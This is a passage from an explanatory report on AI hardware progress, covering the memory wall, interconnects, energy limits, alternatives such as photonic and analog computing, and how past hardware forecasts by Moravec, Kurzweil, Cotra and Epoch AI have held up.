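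The gap between compute and bandwidth growth matters more for a forecast when measured per dollar. Launch prices rose about 15% a year, so bandwidth per dollar grew only about 7% a year. The MIT group's figure for the fastest GPU of each year is 5.6%, which means a doubling every 13 years. A buyer whose work depended entirely on bandwidth would have gained far less than the 30 to 49% annual improvement in peak price-performance. Shorter number formats would have helped somewhat, since a four-bit weight takes a quarter as long to read as a 16-bit one.

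Memory makers can't easily close the gap. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* reports that the cost per bit of DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM, has improved only modestly because denser designs cost more to manufacture. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* found that bandwidth rises two to three times per GPU generation, but found no improvement in latency, the delay before the first data arrive. Extra bandwidth doesn't shorten that delay, so latency still limits how fast a single user can get an answer.

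Some designers sacrifice memory capacity for other gains. *RPU* (2026) proposes a form of HBM with less capacity but lower energy use and cost. Groq's chips avoid HBM and keep weights in about 230 megabytes of fast memory on the processor. But Llama 3 70B at FP8 is 300 times too large for one such chip, as *InferBench* notes, so a buyer needs hundreds of them to run it.

### Links between chips

Developers split large models across many GPUs, which have to exchange results at every layer. NVLink, Nvidia's link between GPUs in the same rack, carries 1.8 terabytes per second on Blackwell, counting both directions, up from 0.16 on the P100. That is growth of about 35% a year over eight years, which is faster than memory bandwidth has grown but much slower than arithmetic speed has. Connections between racks are roughly ten to twenty times slower than NVLink.

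Electrical signals weaken along a cable, and at 200 gigabits per second they become unreadable within a short length, so Nvidia packs 72 GPUs tightly into one cabinet. Its network switches can also sum the GPUs' results and send back the total, which Dally says halves the traffic.

Data movement could eventually limit training too. In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) modelled three-month training runs and found that above about 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 100 times the largest run at the time, chips would start to spend substantial time idle, waiting for data. Larger batches or models with fewer, wider layers would raise that threshold, if they train equally well.

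### How far engineering has got round the memory wall

Inference, the running of trained models, has become cheaper despite the memory wall, mostly because of batching, which processes many requests together. A rack of Nvidia's newest generation, Vera Rubin, produced 804 tokens per second for five simultaneous requests and 48,929 for 1,536, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). The larger batch gave 61 times the output from similar hardware, but each user received 32 tokens per second instead of 161, and some waited more than nine seconds for the first token.

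Caching saves computation as well. An agent sends nearly the same text back to the model at every step, and SemiAnalysis found that systems could reuse stored results for more than 95% of it. With speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, so reading the weights once can yield several tokens. Operators also run prefill and decode on separate machines suited to each task. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, allows all these methods in its test of AI agents because real services use them.

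Larger linked racks can spread a model's weights across dozens of GPUs, which can then read them in parallel and have more room for caches. Nvidia says a GB300 rack can run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200, and it attributes the gain to linking 72 GPUs. Some of that gain probably comes from FP4, a number format the H200 doesn't support. Software improvements alone made the H100 2.5 to 3 times as fast on one set of benchmarks within six months of its first results.

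Vera Rubin shows that inference performance can improve much more than arithmetic performance. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reported up to twice the performance in training but more than ten times the throughput per watt for agents. In Nvidia's own test three months earlier, the gain for agents was up to 30-fold (Koparkar, 2026, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*). The difference suggests how much results depend on the choice of workload, and sellers tend to choose a flattering one.

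In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). The estimate combines chip sales with an index that accounts for memory and communication as well as FLOP/s, which Li introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026).

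Both figures are totals, so much of the growth reflects the purchase of more chips. Dividing one by the other removes that effect. Each unit of 8-bit computing capacity did about 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year earlier. If 8-bit operations per dollar grew 30% over the same year, agentic work per dollar grew about 2.3-fold. This is strong evidence that slow memory has not yet cancelled the gains in arithmetic. It is weaker evidence about the long run, because it covers one year in which buyers were moving to much larger linked racks. Moving from eight linked GPUs to 72 gives a large one-time gain, and another ninefold increase would take a rack of about 650 GPUs.

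### Electricity and cooling

A chip's purchase price is only part of the cost of computation:

cost per operation = chip price / lifetime operations + energy per operation × price of energy

If a B300 costs $40,000 and lasts five years, the chip costs $8,000 a year. It draws 1,100 watts. With another 20% for cooling and other overhead, it uses about 11,600 kilowatt-hours a year, which cost about $925 at 8 cents each. Electricity is about a tenth of the combined cost of chip and power. But if operations per dollar of chip cost kept rising 30% a year and energy use per operation stayed the same, electricity would cost as much as the chip after about eight years. After that, further cuts in chip prices would reduce the combined cost less and less.

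Power also adds to construction costs. A rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs draws 120 kilowatts, according to Stanford University. Cold air can't remove that much heat, so operators have to pump liquid through plates on the chips. Where the grid can supply only a fixed amount of power, operations per watt determine how much computation a site can do.

Much of the energy goes into moving data. By Dally's figures for an older manufacturing process, reading a 32-bit word from a small memory on the chip takes about 5 picojoules. Reading it from a large memory spread over the whole chip takes about 50 picojoules, of which 45 go into carrying the address and the data across the chip. Reading it from memory off the chip takes about 500 picojoules, more than 300 times the energy of a simple multiplication and addition.

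HBM uses less energy, about 4 picojoules per bit. Even so, reading 8 terabytes per second takes about 250 watts, nearly a quarter of the B300's power. Quadrupling the bandwidth at the same energy per bit would take almost all of the chip's power, so designers can't greatly increase memory bandwidth without also dealing with its energy use.

### The physical limits

In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least

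E = kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A B300 running FP4 at its peak uses about 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, as much as 27 million such erasures.

Practical chips have to operate well above the Landauer limit because random heat motion can flip a bit. The probability of a flip falls roughly as e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy that holds the bit in place. A Blackwell GPU has 208 billion transistors. If each switched two billion times per second, the chip would make about 10²⁸ switches a year, and keeping expected errors below one a year would take about 65 kT per switch, or about 90 times the Landauer limit. Each operation takes more energy still, because it needs many switches and the chip has to charge the wires between them.

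Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how much these effects limit the efficiency of CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all of today's processors. They added up the energy per operation used to switch transistors, charge wires, and supply the current that leaks through transistors when they are off. For each component, they combined Landauer's principle with earlier estimates and data from real hardware. Their central estimate of the ceiling was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of processors at the time. This estimate assumes that chips keep erasing bits in the usual way, and it excludes the energy used by off-chip memory.

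The B300 performs 14,000 trillion FP4 operations per second on 1,100 watts, or 1.3 × 10¹³ per joule, which leaves room for about a 370-fold improvement in efficiency. Ho and colleagues estimated a 200-fold improvement in 2023, but the room hasn't grown since then. GPUs had no FP4 circuits at the time, so the researchers had to convert from longer formats, and their estimate implies a starting efficiency that the B300 still doesn't reach in FP4. The factor of two between the estimates equals about two years of progress.

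*Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024) found that efficiency doubles about every two years. At that rate, chips would achieve the remaining 370-fold improvement and reach the ceiling in about 18 years, in the early 2040s. At the 55% a year that the MIT group found for the fastest GPUs, it would take 13 years. The ceiling is uncertain, but a tenfold error would move the date by only about seven years at Rahman's rate.

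The energy efficiency of recent chips has improved much more slowly when the number format stays the same. Rahman lists the H100 at 1.4 trillion FP16 operations per second per watt. The B300, which is three years newer, reaches about 2.0 trillion, a gain of roughly 14% a year. At that pace, chips would take more than 45 years to reach the physical limit, so it is unlikely to stop progress before 2040. The more immediate risk is that efficiency grows too slowly for chips to get close to that limit.

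### Optical links and optical arithmetic

Light can be used to carry data between chips or to do arithmetic, but carrying data is much closer to the market. Light loses little strength over distance, so optical links can help more chips work closely together. Optical cables already connect racks, and in 2025 Nvidia announced network switches with the optical parts built into the chip package, which saves power. Better links can raise the share of peak speed that a system reaches, but not the peak itself.

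Optical arithmetic is meant to reduce the energy used in multiplication. A photonic chip encodes numbers in the strength of light beams and multiplies them as the light passes through its components. *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration* (Ahmed et al., 2025) describes a processor from the company Lightmatter that ran an image classifier, the 2018 language model BERT, and programs that play Atari games. Its accuracy was close to that of electronic chips on many tasks. It performed 65.5 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format, using 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of light.

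That works out to 0.8 trillion operations per second per watt, below the H100's 1.4 trillion, even though the comparison leaves out the rest of the server. Much of the energy goes into converting digital numbers to light and back. Optical components are also far larger than transistors, and the weights still have to come from electronic memory.

### Analog, reversible and thermodynamic computing

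Analog in-memory computing addresses the memory wall by doing calculations where the weights are stored, so the weights don't have to move. The chip stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell. When it applies voltages to a grid of cells, the current through each cell is the product of its voltage and weight, and the currents add up where wires meet.

The drawback is low precision, because conductances are noisy and drift over time. In *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips*, Zuo and colleagues (2025) inverted 16-by-16 matrices to 24-bit precision by repeatedly correcting a rough analog answer. They projected 100 times the energy efficiency of digital processors, but they tested small matrix problems, not an AI model. Language models may not need such precision. In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel and colleagues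 (2025) trained models of up to 3.8 billion parameters to tolerate simulated analog noise, and these performed about as well as digital versions with four-bit weights. Limited capacity is harder to fix, because every weight needs its own cell on the chip and the KV cache changes with every token.

Reversible computing attacks the Landauer limit, which applies only when a chip erases information. It also attacks a much larger loss. An ordinary circuit turns the energy stored on a wire into heat each time it switches. A reversible circuit charges the wire gradually and then recovers most of the energy, losing about

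(RC / t) × CV²

per switch, where R is resistance, C capacitance, V voltage and t the time the switch takes. Switching ten times more slowly cuts the loss tenfold. The start-up Vaire Computing reported in 2025 that a test chip had recovered part of the energy in small circuits, but it ran no AI model. The price of the saving is speed. A slower chip needs more silicon for the same work, and while electricity is only about a tenth of the cost of computation, that is a poor trade.

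Thermodynamic computing uses heat noise in circuits to perform computations. Some AI methods need random samples, which digital chips have to calculate but noisy circuits produce naturally. *Thermodynamic computing system for AI applications* (Melanson et al., 2025) describes eight coupled circuits on a circuit board that were used to draw random samples and invert small matrices. *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* (Jelinčič et al., 2025), from the company Extropic, calculates that chips of its design could match GPUs on a simple image test with about 10,000 times less energy. That figure comes from a model of the full system, not a measurement. Today's language models spend most of their computation on matrix multiplication, so developers would also need new kinds of models to benefit.

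Dally doesn't consider any non-silicon technology competitive yet. Deployment so far is consistent with his view. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* lists photonic and analog designs as in development, but none among the architectures that have seen real deployment. Dally's employer sells the silicon chips these technologies would replace, though the Lightmatter result supports him. Proponents answer that early prototypes are a poor guide to what a mature design could do. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin et al., 2025) projects 500 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt for a machine that combines optics with analog electronics, more than 100 times the B300's figure. The prototype held a few hundred weights, compared with 70 billion in Llama 3 70B. A forecast for the next five years can reasonably leave these technologies out, but one that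 runs past 2040 should give them some weight.

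## Projecting the rate, and how earlier projections held up

Forecasters of AI usually turn a growth rate for hardware into a forecast by multiplying three quantities, as in Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model*:

effective computation = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

They then compare the result with an estimate of how much computation advanced AI would need.

Computation per dollar grows about 10-fold over ten years if it doubles every 2.95 years, and about 17-fold if it doubles every 2.46 years. At 49% growth a year, it grows 54-fold over the same period, with a range of 22-fold to 159-fold across Epoch AI's interval for that rate.

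Even that range is probably too narrow for a decade, because it rests on a single change of chip generation. Suppose every generation offers 2.33 times as much performance per dollar as the last, as the GB300 does compared with an H100 at its 2025 price. Over ten years, performance per dollar would rise 69-fold if a new generation arrived every two years, but only 17-fold if one arrived every three years, which is below the bottom of the range.

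### Moravec and Kurzweil

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the brain's computing power by comparing the retina with computer programs that detect edges and motion. His 1988 book *Mind Children* put the whole brain at 10 trillion operations per second. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that he had assumed computing costs would continue to halve roughly every two years, and had predicted that a $10,000 computer would reach this level by about 2020 or 2030.

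Ten years later, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) raised the requirement to 100 trillion and cut the price to $1,000. He thought the doubling time had shrunk to 18 months in the 1980s and to about 12 months by the late 1990s, so he expected such machines in the 2020s. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) was less definite and allowed forty years.

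The inventor Ray Kurzweil was bolder. In a 1999 book he predicted that a $1,000 computer would match the brain, a claim that The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* told its readers to take very seriously. He put the brain at 20,000 trillion calculations per second and the date at around 2020, with price-performance doubling every year, as he explained in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008). In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his next book, Kurzweil halved the requirement and moved the date to about 2023. He fitted this curve to twentieth-century machines, where S is calculations per second for $1,000:

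log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The growth rate itself rises in this formula. The doubling time is about 14 months in 2005 and 11 months in 2023.

We can compare these predictions with two chips from 2025. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a gaming card, launched at $999 and performs 56 trillion operations per second at FP32, or about 900 trillion at FP4 without sparsity. Epoch AI's score for the GB300 implies a price of about $42,000, so $1,000 buys about 1.9 trillion operations per second at FP32 or 355 trillion at FP4. The last four columns divide the actual performance for the money by the predicted performance, so 1 means the prediction was exactly right.

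| Forecast | Operations per second | Date | RTX 5080, FP32 | RTX 5080, FP4 | GB300, FP32 | GB300, FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10 trillion for $10,000 | 2020–2030 | 56 | 900 | 1.9 | 355 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 100 trillion for $1,000 | 2020s | 0.56 | 9 | 0.02 | 3.6 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 20,000 trillion for $1,000 | About 2020 | 0.003 | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10,000 trillion for $1,000 | About 2023 | 0.006 | 0.09 | 0.0002 | 0.04 |

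Moravec's first prediction came true by every measure, while both of Kurzweil's failed by all of them. Adjusting for inflation would at most double Kurzweil's scores, which is not enough to change that result.

Whether Moravec's second prediction came true depends on what counts as a calculation. He stated it as 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), and an instruction is not the same as a FLOP. Grace (2015) used a conversion of about 2.3 instructions per FLOP, which lowers the target to about 43 trillion FLOP/s. The gaming card then meets the target even at FP32, while the GB300 still falls short by a factor of more than 20. Both meet it easily at FP4, but Moravec might not have accepted calculations that specialized. He noted that Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, matched a 3-million-MIPS machine when its special chips processed chess moves but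 had only about 1,000 MIPS for anything else. A tensor core multiplying four-bit numbers is similarly specialized, although neural networks need the operation it performs.

Kurzweil's 2005 formula gives 10,000 trillion operations per second per $1,000 for 2023. AMD's RX 7600, a gaming card from that year, cost $269 and ran about 22 trillion operations per second at FP32, or 81 trillion per $1,000, roughly 120 times less than the formula gives. *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* adds this card to Kurzweil's chart and finds the trend essentially unbroken, but the chart spans about twenty powers of ten, so a gap of that size is easy to overlook.

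Kurzweil went wrong by extending an unusually fast period. Computation per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years for a quarter of a century, according to AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing*, but by 2017 the same gain was taking 10 to 16 years. He did expect silicon to reach its limits in about 2020, but he thought another technology would take over "without missing a beat", as The New York Review of Books quoted him, and no successor has arrived.

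### The biological anchors report

In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra forecast when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. She estimated the computation required from comparisons with biology, such as the brain's computing power and the computation in evolution. For hardware, she assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025 and that this would double every 2.5 years, up to a ceiling about a million times the 2020 level. A millionfold gain takes about 20 doublings, or 50 years, so hardware would reach the ceiling around 2070.

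Cotra chose a doubling time of 2.5 years as a compromise. Price-performance had recently doubled only every three to four years, which she thought probably reflected diminishing returns, but the older trend of doubling every one to two years had lasted much longer and continued through several changes of technology. She also expected a one-time gain from chips specialised for deep learning and, later, further gains from optical computing, three-dimensional circuits or something nobody had thought of. Hadshar collects these reasons in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* and notes that Cotra considered the hardware numbers the least robust in her report.

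In 2022 Cotra raised the starting value nearly tenfold, to 3.8 × 10¹⁸, and kept the doubling time. Her reference chip, Nvidia's V100, was out of date, and its successor was two to three times as powerful. Large companies also paid only a third to a half of the rental prices she had used, and training runs were reaching about half of peak speed instead of a third. Together, these corrections would raise the starting value by a factor of 6 to 14.

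The revision was a good one. A GB300 that runs at half its FP16 peak for three years does about 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar of chip price, or twice that at FP8. Including the cost of servers and electricity would lower both figures. The original value was therefore several times too low, although the growth rate was reasonable. An error in the starting value moves every later date by the same amount, which is about eight years for a tenfold error at a 2.5-year doubling time.

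A group of superforecasters, people with strong forecasting tournament records, were more pessimistic in 2022. Hadshar reports that their median forecast for 2024 was 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, and their forecasts for later years imply a doubling every 4.1 years until 2050. They were asked about the retail price of a widely used processor, so their forecasts excluded bulk discounts and savings specific to machine learning. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate for actual hardware was already outside their 90% interval.

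Cotra's date for transformative AI, 2050, now looks too late, mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews a comparison of her assumptions with data from 2020 to 2025 and finds that she came close on both spending and hardware price-performance. But she expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, and the data showed 200%.

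### Epoch AI's levelling-off

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, from 2022, forecast when GPUs would stop improving. Using data on 1,948 GPUs, Epoch AI found that transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all the growth in speed. It projected both forward, assuming that transistors would stop shrinking between 0.7 and 3 nanometres and that each core would need a minimum number of transistors. In the median projection, GPUs reach the transistor-size limit in 2030 and the transistors-per-core limit in 2033. Performance is projected to level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

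These figures are for FP32 without tensor cores. On that measure, Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card reached the bottom of the projected range in 2025, at about 1.05 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If FP32 speed keeps growing at the 28% a year found in Epoch AI's data, GPUs would reach the top in about 2034, so the projection could still prove right. But it is a poor guide to AI performance, because the model leaves out the methods that let the GB300 run 1.5 × 10¹⁶ operations per second at FP4, 15 times the top of the range. The model also leaves out stacked chips. Its price-performance figure for the final GPUs, 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar, seems to be a mistake, because a chip running at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for three years does about 10²² FLOP in total, before dividing by the chip's price.

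Engineers have announced the end of miniaturisation before. Moravec recalled a wave of such articles in the mid-1970s, when the finest details on chips were about 3 micrometres across, and another in 1996. Both times, the industry found ways round every obstacle the articles listed. *The pace of progress 4 years later*, a review of an earlier forecast, similarly argues that claimed physical limits often understate how much scaling is possible. These precedents are better evidence about transistor density than about cost, and the cost per transistor did stop falling.

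### Hardware progress that depends on research

Cotra treated the hardware rate as given. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, also written at Open Philanthropy, makes it depend on how much research goes into chips. In simplified form,

price-performance ∝ (cumulative research effort)^r

where the effort can come from people or from AI. Suppose r is 5 and each year's research adds 7% to the total. Price-performance then grows by 1.07⁵ − 1, or 40% a year, close to the historical rate. If AI doubles the amount of research done each year, the total grows by 14% and price-performance by 93%. But if research then stays at the new level, the next year adds only 12% to a larger total, and growth slips to 78%. Steady progress needs research that keeps growing, which is how the model represents diminishing returns. AI could supply that growth, because better chips can run more AI researchers, who design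 better chips. Allowing AI to speed up research in this way, in software as well as hardware, moved the model's median date for human-level AI from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten.

Kurzweil's 2005 appendix contains a similar feedback loop without the diminishing returns. He assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. These assumptions produce exponential growth, and adding a growing budget makes the growth rate itself rise. Chip designers have since gained far faster computers and far more money, but progress has fallen well short of his curve.

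Sceptics see this as a reason to doubt that AI will do better. Density has kept rising only because the industry has spent more and more on research, and much of that research consists of slow experiments on real wafers in expensive factories. Optimists reply that earlier computers only ran simulations and layout tools while people did the thinking. AI that can do an engineer's whole job would expand the research workforce much faster than hiring can.

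The optimists' case is stronger for chip design than for manufacturing. Circuits, number formats and links between chips can improve through thought and simulation, and each new design takes effect as soon as a factory can make it. But some of those gains are nearly used up. Instruction overhead, for example, can't fall below zero, however large the workforce. AI seems more likely to make the remaining gains arrive sooner than to add many new ones, at least until it can also speed up factories.

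Near-term forecasts tend to use constant rates. For its *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, the AI Futures Project assumed that chips would improve 1.35-fold a year and production would grow 1.65-fold, so total AI computing capacity would grow about 2.2-fold. That has proved slightly low, as Epoch AI estimated 2.6-fold growth for the year to November 2026, measured at 8-bit precision.

### How much the rate matters

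Training computation grows fivefold a year, by Epoch AI's estimate. On a logarithmic scale,

hardware's share = ln(1 + hardware growth) / ln(growth in training computation)

If hardware price-performance improves 30% a year, it accounts for 16% of the fivefold annual growth in compute, measured in logs (ln 1.30 / ln 5). At 49% a year, it accounts for 25%. Most of the rest comes from spending, which grows 3.5-fold a year.

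The choice between 30% and 49% therefore makes little difference while spending grows this fast, but a large one if spending slows.

| Growth in spending | Hardware's share | Years to 1,000 times the computation, at 30% | Years, at 49% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold a year | 17–24% | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| 1.5-fold a year | 39–50% | 10.3 | 8.6 |
| None | 100% | 26.3 | 17.3 |

If spending kept growing 3.5-fold a year, it would rise a thousandfold in five and a half years, but larger projects take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to construction. On that basis, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing hardware in about 2035 instead of 2030.

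In Hadshar's comparison, putting the superforecasters' median inputs into Cotra's model moves the forecast date from 2050 to about 2090. Most of the delay comes from slower projected growth in spending and, to a lesser extent, in price-performance.

The two rates are also linked. Sales of AI chips pay for much of the research that improves them, so if spending stops growing, research budgets probably will too. In Davidson's model, price-performance would then grow more slowly just when it was the only remaining source of growth in computation, unless AI took over enough of the research to make up the difference.
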